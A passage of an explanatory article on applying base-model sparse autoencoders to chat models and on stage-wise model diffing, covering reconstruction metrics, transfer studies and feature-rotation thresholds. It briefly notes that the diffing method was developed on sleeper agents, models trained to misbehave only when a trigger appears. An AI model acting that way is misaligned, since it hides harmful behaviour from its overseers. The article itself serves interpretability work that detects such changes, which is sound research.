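# Reusing base-model sparse autoencoders on chat models and fine-tuning them across training stages

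## Background: sparse autoencoders, chat models and how reconstruction is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. People can often describe what a direction represents, so the set works as a dictionary of features for reading the model's internal state.

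Many public dictionaries describe base models, which are language models that have been pretrained on large amounts of text and not trained further. Developers make the chat models people talk to by giving base models more training. When a chat model does something nobody intended, someone may want to know what the later training changed, but often the only dictionary available is for the base model.

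OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case of unintended behavior. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins often, and OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward happened to favor metaphors with creatures in them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality produced 66.7% of them while accounting for 2.5% of responses. OpenAI could inspect its own training rewards, but an outside researcher who downloads an open model has only the base model, the chat model and any published dictionaries.

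### The residual stream and its features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a vector from layer to layer, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This vector is called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. This makes the residual stream useful to study but risky to alter, since an error there reaches all later layers.

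Reading such a vector one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because a neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things and a concept tends to be spread over many neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and the overlaps seldom cause problems because only a few concepts matter for any one token. If this is right, the meaningful units are directions that do not line up with individual neurons, and finding them requires a dedicated method.

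*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence that SAE features are better than single channels of the residual stream at predicting properties such as sentiment and language. Gao and colleagues used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and, for each one, compared the feature that best predicted the answer with the channel that best predicted it. On the small model GPT-2, the features predicted substantially better. They note that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural to expect.

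### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. Let x be an activation vector with n entries, and let the dictionary have M features, where M is much larger than n. (For Qwen3-8B, one published dictionary has about 64,000 features for a vector of 4,096 numbers.) The encoder computes how strongly each feature fires, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

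W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that turns most of the encoder's scores into zeros. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction of feature i, written dᵢ. The reconstruction is then a weighted sum:

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

with nearly all of the weights equal to zero. A feature thus has two parts that can change separately: its activation, which differs from token to token, and its direction, which stays fixed once training ends. Lieberum and colleagues call these entries "latents", to keep what an SAE has learned apart from the concepts that the language model may really represent.

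Training minimizes a loss of the form

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. Sparsity has to come from somewhere, because a dictionary with so many spare directions could otherwise rebuild every vector from a dense mixture that means nothing to anyone. Three rules are in common use:

- The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of all the activations, ‖f‖₁, so that training pushes weak ones to zero.
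- TopK keeps the k largest activations on each token, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty term.
- JumpReLU sets to zero any activation below a threshold learned separately for each feature, and penalizes the number that remain, ‖f‖₀.

The L1 penalty is known to shrink all activations, including those that should be large, because it penalizes their size as well as their presence. Gao and colleagues give this as one reason for using TopK. For the same reason, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who introduced JumpReLU dictionaries in *Jumping Ahead*, penalize the number of active features directly.

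### From base model to chat model

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually runs in stages, and each stage has its own data and ends with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generally comes first. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human judgments, as in reinforcement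 learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Recipes differ in how many of these stages they include and in what order.

Developers often publish only the base model and the final chat model, and comparing them measures the combined effect of every post-training stage in between. As Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Drift*, chat models also work inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's message from the reply. A base dictionary applied to a chat model in normal use is therefore handling both a model and a text format that it was not trained on.

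### Measuring a reconstruction

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. A TopK dictionary fixes L0 at k, so a poor fit to the activations shows up entirely as reconstruction error. With L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries, a poor fit can also raise L0, so comparing them with TopK dictionaries on reconstruction error alone can be misleading.

The error itself needs a scale, since activations vary enormously in size between layers and models. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) supplies one by dividing the SAE's mean squared error by the error of a trivial guess, namely the average activation x̄ every time:

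FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the mean activation. Explained variance is one minus FVU. Both metrics weight all variance equally, whether or not later layers use it.

Loss recovered addresses that gap by running the language model on the reconstruction. The researcher replaces the activation with the SAE's version of it, lets the remaining layers finish their work, and records the model's own prediction loss (the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next). This is splicing the SAE in. The resulting loss is then placed on a scale between two reference points:

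loss recovered = (loss with activation deleted − loss with SAE spliced in) / (loss with activation deleted − untouched loss)

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, published the figures for a worked example. They took a dictionary trained on layer 16 of the base model Mistral-7B and spliced it into the chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on ordinary text, leaving out fewer than 1% of activations because of their extreme size. The untouched chat model had a loss of 1.70. With the activation deleted, meaning set to zero, the loss was 10.37. With the base dictionary spliced in it was 1.80. So

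(10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57 / 8.67 = 98.85%

On the same activations, the dictionary explained only 60.9% of the variance (an FVU of about 0.39) using 126 features per token, even though the score above looks almost perfect.

Part of the discrepancy is legitimate, since much of the missing variance may have little influence on the next token. The rest comes from the lower reference point. A loss of 10.37 is the natural logarithm of 32,000, the size of Mistral-7B's vocabulary, so deleting the residual stream halfway through the model leaves it doing exactly as well as picking tokens at random. Nearly any dictionary scores well against that baseline. A dictionary that raised the loss from 1.70 to 2.57 would severely damage the model, cutting the typical probability of the correct next token from about 18% to under 8%, but it would still score 90%.

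In a case almost as extreme, Kissane and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer about 50 instructions and spliced in the base dictionary only on the answers. The loss rose from 0.16 to 0.49, which means the probability assigned to a typical token fell from roughly 85% to 61%. The untouched loss was low because the model always chose its most likely token and the loss was then measured on those choices. Although the loss tripled, the loss recovered was still 97.42%. This measure can also exceed 100%. On the users' prompts, a dictionary trained on the chat model scored 100.9% because the spliced model predicted the prompts slightly better than the untouched one. They warn that these prompt figures are hard to interpret because instruction training does not teach a model to predict the user's words.

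Gao and colleagues suggest a more demanding measure, which is how much pretraining compute it would take to build a model as good as the one with the SAE spliced in. Their largest dictionary, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss on the usual scale, but GPT-4 with that dictionary in place performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Few later papers report this figure, perhaps because it requires a family of comparable models of different sizes. Lieberum and colleagues more simply report the increase in loss, which is 0.10 in the Mistral example and is the better number to look for when a paper gives both measures.

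None of these measures shows that an SAE's features are good. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with a direction for every possible vector could reconstruct everything perfectly using one active feature per token, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Like the first Gemma Scope paper a year earlier, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) states that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

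### Steering as a test

A feature that fires whenever a model misbehaves may be a cause of the misbehavior or merely a companion to it. Steering is the usual way to find out. The researcher changes the residual stream while the model runs,

h′ = h + αd

where h is the activation, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, a set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives an example in which a model answered an English prompt and drifted into Chinese partway through. The team ranked the features by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. This is a single illustration and comes with no success rate. A fuller test works in both directions, so that removing the feature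 stops the behavior and adding it brings the behavior on where it would not otherwise occur. Passing that test still leaves open when the model acquired the behavior, because steering acts on one finished checkpoint.

### The cost of a dictionary for every checkpoint

The obvious solution to the opening problem is to train a new dictionary for the chat model and another for each checkpoint along the way, but this takes a lot of compute and storage. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute for the first Gemma Scope at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it covers. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store the activations for a single location in a single layer of that model, and about 20 pebibytes for the whole project. For its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports roughly 110 petabytes.

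A new checkpoint also can't reuse the stored activations, because its own are different. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and Gemma Scope covers three locations in each, so training one dictionary per location takes 126 dictionaries. A base model and three post-training checkpoints would need 504, and more if the dictionaries also varied in size or sparsity.

Publishers have therefore avoided training a separate dictionary from scratch for every chat model. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* have dictionaries for the base version only. McDougall and colleagues made dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by fine-tuning the base dictionaries on the chat models' replies. Separately trained dictionaries are also harder to compare, because two SAEs trained from different random starting points list their features in different orders, and researchers must match the features first. A crosscoder,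 an SAE variant trained on two models at once, avoids this by giving both models a shared dictionary. It takes less compute to apply the base dictionary to the chat model unchanged, which worked for Mistral-7B and several other models, or to fine-tune it stage by stage and measure how far each feature's direction turns, a method known as stage-wise diffing.

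## The case for using the base dictionary unchanged

The simplest way to study a chat model with a base dictionary is to leave the dictionary unchanged, pass the chat model's activations through the encoder and read off the features. This requires no training, and every feature keeps its number and direction. Someone who has already worked out what a feature responds to in the base model can look at the same feature in the chat model without first matching two dictionaries.

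A dictionary trained on the base model could work on the chat model even though the two models behave very differently. Post-training starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them, and a large change in behavior doesn't need a large change in activations. For example, a model that refuses a request may represent the request in much the same way as a model that complies with it.

The structure of an SAE makes the requirement fairly precise. Suppose the base model produces the activation x on some token and the chat model produces x + δ on the same token. As long as the same features stay active, the reconstruction moves by DEδ, where E holds the encoder weights of the active features and D holds their decoder directions. The error on the chat model is then

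(x − x̂) + (δ − DEδ)

The first bracket is the error that the dictionary already made on the base model. The second is the part of the shift that the active features can't express. This second term is small if post-training barely moved the activation, but it can also be small after a large shift that only strengthened or weakened features that were already active. If the shift activates other dictionary features, they may capture some of it too. So the base dictionary should fail mainly where post-training moves activations in directions that the dictionary lacks, or so far from their old range that the encoder encodes them incorrectly.

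### The first test: Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5

Kissane and colleagues tested this in July 2024 on Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, each paired with its chat version. For each pair, they trained one dictionary on the base model and another on the chat model, at the same middle layer. They trained all four on the Pile, a large public collection of text, without a chat template. They then tested each dictionary on both models in its pair, using 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile and excluding the few activations with extreme norms.

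| Model being read | Dictionary | L0 | Loss added | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | base | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | base | 95 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | chat | 72 | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | chat | 27 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | base | 18 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
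| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base | 22 | 0.36 | 96.58% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat | 44 | 0.38 | 96.47% | 69.9% |

On the Mistral chat model, the base dictionary nearly matches the chat dictionary on loss. It also degrades the chat model slightly less than it degrades the base model (0.10 against 0.12). Anyone who mainly wants the reconstruction to keep the chat model working could reasonably use the base dictionary unchanged.

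Explained variance is less encouraging. The base dictionary leaves 39.1% of the variance in the Mistral chat model's activations unexplained, compared with 30.8% for the chat dictionary. That is about a quarter more, even though the base dictionary uses 25 more features per token. Which metric to trust depends on the purpose. A researcher studying what post-training changed has reason to worry about the unexplained variance, because it may contain some of the change.

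The disagreement is sharper in the Qwen results. The base dictionary adds 0.24 to the chat model's loss, compared with 0.43 for the chat model's own dictionary, even though it explains 17 points less of the variance and uses a third fewer features. Post-training may explain why the worse reconstruction gives better predictions. Without either dictionary, Qwen's chat model has a loss of 2.99 on the Pile and its base model 2.29, so post-training seems to have made the model worse at predicting raw text. The base dictionary can rebuild activations only from base features, so it may pull the chat model part of the way back toward the base model, which would improve its predictions on raw text.

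This is a guess, but it points to a weakness in using loss on ordinary text to test transfer. A dictionary could score well because it erased some of the effects of post-training.

Transfer from chat to base models is harder to interpret, because there are only two model pairs and they differ in which direction works better. For Mistral, dictionaries transfer better from base to chat. The chat dictionary explains only 52.6% of the variance in the base model, where the base dictionary explains 68.1%, and it more than doubles the added loss. For Qwen, transfer works better from chat to base. The chat dictionary falls less than 5 points short of the base dictionary on the base model, while the base dictionary falls 17 points short of the chat dictionary on the chat model.

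In an interim report, Kissane and colleagues concluded that the residual streams of base and chat models are often very similar, and that base dictionaries can probably be used to interpret and steer chat models. The base dictionary failed outright on a third pair, Gemma v1 2B. They attributed this to unusually large differences between the pair's base and chat weights.

### Testing on a chat model's own replies

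Chat models don't usually process raw text like that in the Pile. Lieberum and colleagues ran a test closer to normal use on Gemma 2 9B. In addition to their base-model dictionaries, they trained dictionaries on the chat model at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. They then had the chat model write 1,024 replies to prompts from the fine-tuning data of an earlier Google model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and spliced both kinds of dictionary into the chat model as it processed those replies.

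The base dictionaries raised the loss only a little, and only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did. The gap in unexplained variance was again wider than the gap in loss. So the pattern from Mistral also appeared in a different model family, on different text and with a different kind of SAE (JumpReLU instead of L1).

Lieberum and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Fine-tuning might mostly "re-weight" features the base model already had and add some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. A base dictionary can represent the re-weighted features because re-weighting uses existing directions. It would miss the new features, which would raise the unexplained variance but barely change the loss.

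They present this as speculation, and other explanations would fit the same results. The base dictionary might rebuild the old features less accurately on text in a chat format. They tested one simple alternative, that the chat model's activations differ only in size. Rescaling them to match the base model's average norm reduced the number of active features but made the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy very slightly worse.

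Even if the guess about re-weighting is right, it only partly supports reuse. The base dictionary would cover most of what the chat model represents, which is enough for many purposes, but the features it missed would be the ones that post-training created. "Little effect on next-token prediction" also describes an average. A feature that fires in one reply out of a thousand can hardly change the average loss, however much it changes that reply, and a researcher looking for an unintended behavior may be looking for such a feature.

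Splicing in the base dictionary sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on the users' prompts. This fits the suggestion above about Qwen, since the base dictionary again helped on text that post-training had not taught the model to predict.

### Using base features to change a chat model

Reconstruction scores matter less when a feature only has to work for a particular task. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) wanted to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They used the base version's dictionaries because no others were public.

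The first check of fit used 409,000 tokens of web text. Splicing in the dictionary added 0.8631 to the base model's loss and 0.8860 to the chat model's. The difference is only 0.023, so the dictionary fits the chat model almost as well as it fits the base model. It is a rough fit for both, though, because the added loss multiplies the typical probability of the correct next token by about 0.42 in the base model and 0.41 in the chat model.

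Their main experiment gives better evidence. They picked features that fired often on texts about bioweapons and rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these features fired in the chat model, they set its activation to a fixed negative value, which pushes the residual stream away from that feature's direction. They tested the model on hazardous biology questions that it had answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options before the intervention. Intervening on 10 features from layer 3 made it fail a significant share of these questions.

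The drop in accuracy could have come from any large disturbance at the right moment, so a control experiment kept the same triggers but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. The model then forgot substantially less, and its loss on ordinary text rose more. Directions learned from the base model therefore had a specific effect in the chat model, which is necessary for steering with the base model's dictionary.

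The intervention harmed the model's answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions more than an existing fine-tuning method did, although it added less loss on web text. Farrell and colleagues had no chat dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, so they could not say whether one would have done better. They did train a dictionary directly on the chat version of the older Gemma v1 2B, but with that dictionary, random directions removed the knowledge just as well as the chosen ones. The models and dictionaries differ too much for a fair comparison, but training on the chat model evidently doesn't guarantee directions with a specific effect.

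### Checking individual features after narrower fine-tuning

A dictionary could score well on average even if some of its features now fire on the wrong things. To check for this, a later project for an introductory AI safety course applied public base dictionaries for Mistral-7B and Gemma v1 2B to versions of those models that others had fine-tuned, Mistral for mathematics and Gemma for Python code. For up to 1,000 regularly firing features per model, the team recorded each feature's activations on the same text in the base and fine-tuned versions and computed the correlation between them.

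For Mistral, the mean correlation was 0.958. Each feature also fired about as often as before, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two versions' firing rates on a logarithmic scale. Some features that had been silent in the base model began to fire, but very weakly. A label that was accurate for the base model would most likely still be accurate for the mathematics model.

For Gemma, the mean correlation was 0.39 and the reconstruction was far worse than guessing the average activation. The Python version of Gemma is derived from the chat model on which transfer had already failed, so the two failures are not fully independent. About 10% of the sampled features still had a correlation above 0.8. The team was unsure whether this was meaningful and did not inspect those features by hand.

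The project also suggests a check that takes little compute and can be run before reusing a dictionary. The team compared the raw activations of each base model and its fine-tuned version, which requires no SAE. Their cosine similarity was close to 1 for Mistral and averaged 0.66 for Gemma, which correctly predicted where the dictionary would work. Two cases are too few to establish a threshold. The formula at the start of this section also implies that low similarity may not rule out reuse, because activations can change a lot along directions that the dictionary already contains.

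All of these results come from general web text, the kind of text the dictionaries were trained on. The features kept their meaning there, but the project did not establish how they behave on mathematics problems, where the fine-tuning should matter most.

### Transfer at different depths

The Mistral and Qwen dictionaries are from the middle of their models, and the deepest one in the Gemma 2 9B comparison is from about three quarters of the way through. Transfer might work differently near the output, where a model uses its internal state to predict the next token.

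Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Most language models write one token after another, but a diffusion model starts with a passage of masked tokens and fills them in over several rounds. The team trained separate TopK dictionaries on the base and chat versions with identical settings, at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27, and spliced both kinds into the chat version.

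The base and chat dictionaries behaved almost identically at the first five depths, but at layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary raised the loss much more than the chat dictionary did. When the chat model was answering instructions, transfer also worked in the shallow and middle layers and failed at layer 27. Wang and colleagues conclude that the deepest layer of the base model lacks directions that the chat model uses for following instructions.

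Errors near the output also affect the prediction almost directly. A mismatch that has little effect on loss at a middle layer may raise it noticeably at a late layer, even if the mismatch is no larger there. Under either explanation, a good result at a middle layer is weak evidence for reusing the base dictionary at a late layer.

There are also two reasons to be cautious about the five good results. First, splicing an SAE into an early layer of a diffusion model can lower the loss, so equal changes in loss are harder to interpret than in an ordinary model. Second, the team's version of explained variance divides the error by the total size of the activations, while the usual version divides it by their spread around the mean. If the activations share a large constant part, reproducing it raises both dictionaries' scores and shrinks the difference between them.

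### How good were the chat dictionaries?

In the studies of Mistral, Qwen, Gemma 2 9B and Dream, the base dictionary performed nearly as well as a dictionary trained on the chat model. That result is only impressive if the chat dictionary was good. All of those chat dictionaries were trained on ordinary documents. Lieberum and colleagues wrapped their documents in Gemma's chat markers, but the text was still pretraining text.

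Dictionaries are usually trained on unrelated documents joined end to end and cut into blocks of fixed length, such as 2,048 tokens. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Block* that this is the wrong way to train a dictionary for a chat model. A language model reading such a block can attend to earlier, unrelated documents, which affects its activations. Their alternative, FAST, feeds the model one conversation at a time, in its own chat template.

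Their explanation concerns the gradient, the signal that tells the SAE how to adjust its weights at each training step. They define its signal-to-noise ratio as

GSNR = ‖mean gradient‖² / variance of the gradient

Unrelated text in the block adds to the variance. Assuming this disturbance averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the useful signal, it lowers the ratio without changing the numerator. The measured ratio was 0.50 for FAST and 0.26 for block training.

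The baselines for FAST were two versions of block training, one using pretraining text and one using the same conversations as FAST. All three methods were used to train sparse autoencoders on chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 41 million tokens each. In the main comparison, FAST had a reconstruction error of 0.6468 on a logarithmic scale, against 5.1985 for a baseline. On the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1% of FAST features were rated high quality, against 7.0% and 10.2% for the two baselines.

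None of these dictionaries came from a base model, so the result doesn't directly show that base dictionaries fail. But it suggests that the earlier studies compared the base dictionary with a weak chat dictionary. A chat dictionary trained on real conversations might beat the base dictionary by a wider margin, particularly when tested on real conversations.

It is hard to say how much wider. The 41 million training tokens are few compared with the 800 million that Kissane and colleagues used for Mistral or the 4 to 8 billion used for the Gemma 2 9B chat dictionaries. If the disturbance averages out to zero, as Li and colleagues assume, a longer run should remove more of it and reduce FAST's advantage. The mismatch between documents and conversations would remain, because the additional training data would still be documents.

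### Which models the public dictionaries describe

The first Gemma Scope release trained most of its dictionaries on base models and included chat dictionaries only for the 9B model, at three layers. Llama Scope's dictionaries cover Llama-3.1-8B and were trained on a public collection of pretraining text. Even for Qwen3.5-27B, the one chat model in *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team trained the dictionaries on in-house pretraining data. For most of these models, anyone who wants to study the chat version with a public dictionary has to use the base model's.

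These choices don't show that experts endorse transfer, since base dictionaries are useful in their own right and covering every chat model too would be expensive. The releases also leave out some tokens, and good reconstruction scores may not apply to those tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) documents that Gemma Scope, its successor and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, and that Qwen-Scope filters out activations with large norms without specifying the threshold.

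Some newer work has moved toward chat models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3, on the grounds that these are closer to what people deploy. It trains them on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, rather than on conversations with the model.

In the first Gemma Scope paper, Lieberum and colleagues suggested fine-tuning the base dictionaries on chat interactions if anyone wanted lower reconstruction error. Google DeepMind did this for Gemma Scope 2.

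## The case for fine-tuning the dictionary at each stage

Fine-tuning a base dictionary on a chat model can improve reconstruction, and the changes to the dictionary are also evidence about the model. A frozen dictionary can describe the chat model only with features learned from the base model. Suppose post-training gave a model a single direction for "this request calls for a refusal", which the base model lacked. A frozen dictionary would represent it as a mixture of older features, perhaps for danger and apology, or leave it in the reconstruction error. Someone reading the active features would not learn that the model had a new concept.

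Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that running the base dictionary on both models with the same prompt shows where the chat model uses an existing feature and the base model doesn't. This reveals changes in when a model uses a concept, but it can't show that the concept's direction has changed, because the dictionary's directions are fixed.

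Fine-tuning can show this because of how training moves a direction. For a single token, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the direction of feature i is

∂‖x − x̂‖² / ∂dᵢ = −2 fᵢ(x) (x − x̂)

Each update therefore turns dᵢ toward whatever the reconstruction misses on tokens where feature i fires. These updates are small or cancel out if the feature still fits the new model, but they accumulate if the reconstruction keeps missing the same component. Comparing the old and new directions then shows which features changed and by how much.

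A researcher who fine-tunes a base dictionary on a chat model's conversations changes both the model and the text that the dictionary is trained on. A feature's direction might change because conversations contain things that web pages rarely do, even if the base model would have represented those things in the same way. Stage-wise diffing is a way to separate the two effects.

### Four combinations and two paths

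Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in December 2024 in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a research note that they asked readers to treat as preliminary. They developed it on sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the input. The method combines two models with two datasets:

| | Base data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | S (start) | D (data first) |
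| **New model** | M (model first) | F (final) |

The new model is the fine-tuned one, and the new data includes the text used to fine-tune it, which made up only 1% of the mixture in the sleeper-agent experiments. D and M are controls. In D, the base model reads text it was never fine-tuned on, and in M, the fine-tuned model reads ordinary text.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a dictionary on S, or take an existing one.
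2. Fine-tune one copy of it on D and another copy on M.
3. Fine-tune both of the resulting dictionaries on F.
4. Within each path, measure how far every feature's direction turned during the last step.

This gives two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. They end in two separate dictionaries for F, which need not agree on every feature.

Bricken and colleagues call the four combinations "stages", but these are not the stages of post-training. To study supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a researcher would use the pretrained model as the base model and the SFT checkpoint as the new one. For a later DPO stage, they would use the SFT checkpoint as the base model and the DPO checkpoint as the new one. The method can compare any two checkpoints of the same model.

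### Why feature numbers stay aligned

Comparing direction i before and after fine-tuning makes sense only if i still refers to the same feature. The SAE's loss doesn't fix the numbering, since swapping two features along with their encoder and decoder weights leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Separately trained dictionaries can be only partly matched afterwards, because they don't learn all the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the match got worse as the dictionaries grew. Bricken and colleagues used about 256,000 features, so this kind of matching would probably have left many of them without a reliable partner.

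Starting every version from the same dictionary avoids this problem because features tend to keep their numbers. The gradient changes a feature's direction only on tokens where the feature fires. A feature for French text is therefore updated mainly on French text, so it tends to keep representing French text. Two features could trade places only by passing through intermediate versions that fit the activations worse, and training pushes against that.

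In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) adapted base dictionaries to models that also accept images, then tested the alignment directly. For one of these models, PaliGemma 2, they compared each of about 426,000 adapted features across 26 layers with the base feature of the same number and with its best match anywhere in the base dictionary. They classed 96.41% as preserved, 3.36% as rotated in place and 0.23% as newly emerged, and found none that had moved to a different number.

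The alignment is less reliable when the activations are very different from those the dictionary was trained on. When Batra and colleagues trained on image tokens, directions in the early layers rotated much more, so they used text tokens for their comparisons. An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026), states the underlying assumption that fine-tuning changes particular features and doesn't rotate the whole representation. A pair like Gemma v1 2B, where the base dictionary failed outright on the chat model, would be a poor place to start because many features would probably fire on the wrong tokens from the beginning and then be trained on them.

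A feature's meaning can also change while its number in the dictionary stays the same. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed small models through pretraining, starting the dictionary for each checkpoint from the previous one. Some features kept the same meaning throughout, while others came to represent something else. Features' directions also often kept moving after their meanings had settled. This is an extreme case, because pretraining from random weights changes a model far more than post-training does. Still, it shows that how far a feature's direction turns is an imperfect guide to whether its meaning changed, and that a researcher should read the text that activates the feature both before and after.

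### The two rotations and the threshold

For each feature i, the method computes two cosine similarities:

change of model: cos(dᵢᴰ, dᵢᶠ)

change of data: cos(dᵢᴹ, dᵢᶠ)

where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and each dᵢᶠ comes from the dictionary at the end of its own path. The change-of-model cosine shows how far the feature turns when the new model replaces the base model, with the new data already present. The change-of-data cosine shows how far it turns when the new data arrives, with the new model already present. A value of 1 means that the direction didn't move.

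A feature is a candidate for further study when both cosines are below 0.7. In the first sleeper-agent experiment, 169 features (fewer than one in a thousand) met this condition.

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and about half of the new direction's squared length still lies along the old direction. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so a feature just under the 0.7 threshold is still closely related to the original. Bricken and colleagues give no derivation for the threshold.

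An experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) provides some independent support for a cut-off near 0.7. It added features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. Features whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while features with closer matches tended to be redundant and increase it.

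Two features can be connected even when their cosine similarity is low. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) examined how features in one layer of Pythia-160M contribute to features in the next. In 88% of the 38,125 transitions with a strong causal effect, the target feature had a cosine below 0.7 with both features that contributed to it. This compares layers of one model, so it doesn't directly test a threshold for comparing training checkpoints, but it is a reason to treat 0.7 as a filter rather than a boundary between concepts.

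Batra and colleagues instead use a relative cut-off, counting a feature as strongly rotated if its cosine is in the lowest 25%. For PaliGemma 2, that meant a cosine below 0.881, or an angle of more than about 28 degrees. A relative cut-off always selects some features, even if fine-tuning changed almost nothing, so a fixed cut-off, which can select none, is more useful for checking whether there was any change.

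### An example with four invented features

The features and numbers in this table are invented. Each column gives the cosine between a feature's directions before and after one fine-tuning step.

| Invented feature | S→D: new data, base model | D→F: new model, new data present | S→M: new model, base data | M→F: new data, new model present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101, stable | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
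| 102, turns with the data | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 103, turns with the model | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 104, turns with both | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Only feature 104 is below 0.7 on both D→F and M→F, so it is the only candidate.

The data-first path alone, shown in the S→D and D→F columns, does not distinguish feature 103 from feature 104, because both stay still when the data changes and turn when the model changes. The model-first path separates them, because feature 103 has finished turning by M and feature 104 has not. But the model-first path alone does not distinguish feature 104 from feature 102, since both stay still when the model changes and turn when the data changes.

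Bricken and colleagues found the same problem with real features. In an appendix, they marked the candidate features, which were low on both measures, and plotted the two steps of each path separately. The candidates were mixed with features that turned only for the model on the data-first path, and with features that turned only for the data on the model-first path. Only plotting the last steps of both paths against each other separated the candidates from the rest.

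Comparing the starting dictionary with a final one would be even less selective, since features 102, 103 and 104 would all have turned. Naghashyar et al. and Batra et al. compare only the base and final dictionaries. Their results can show that a feature changed during adaptation, but they can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new data.

### What each pattern supports

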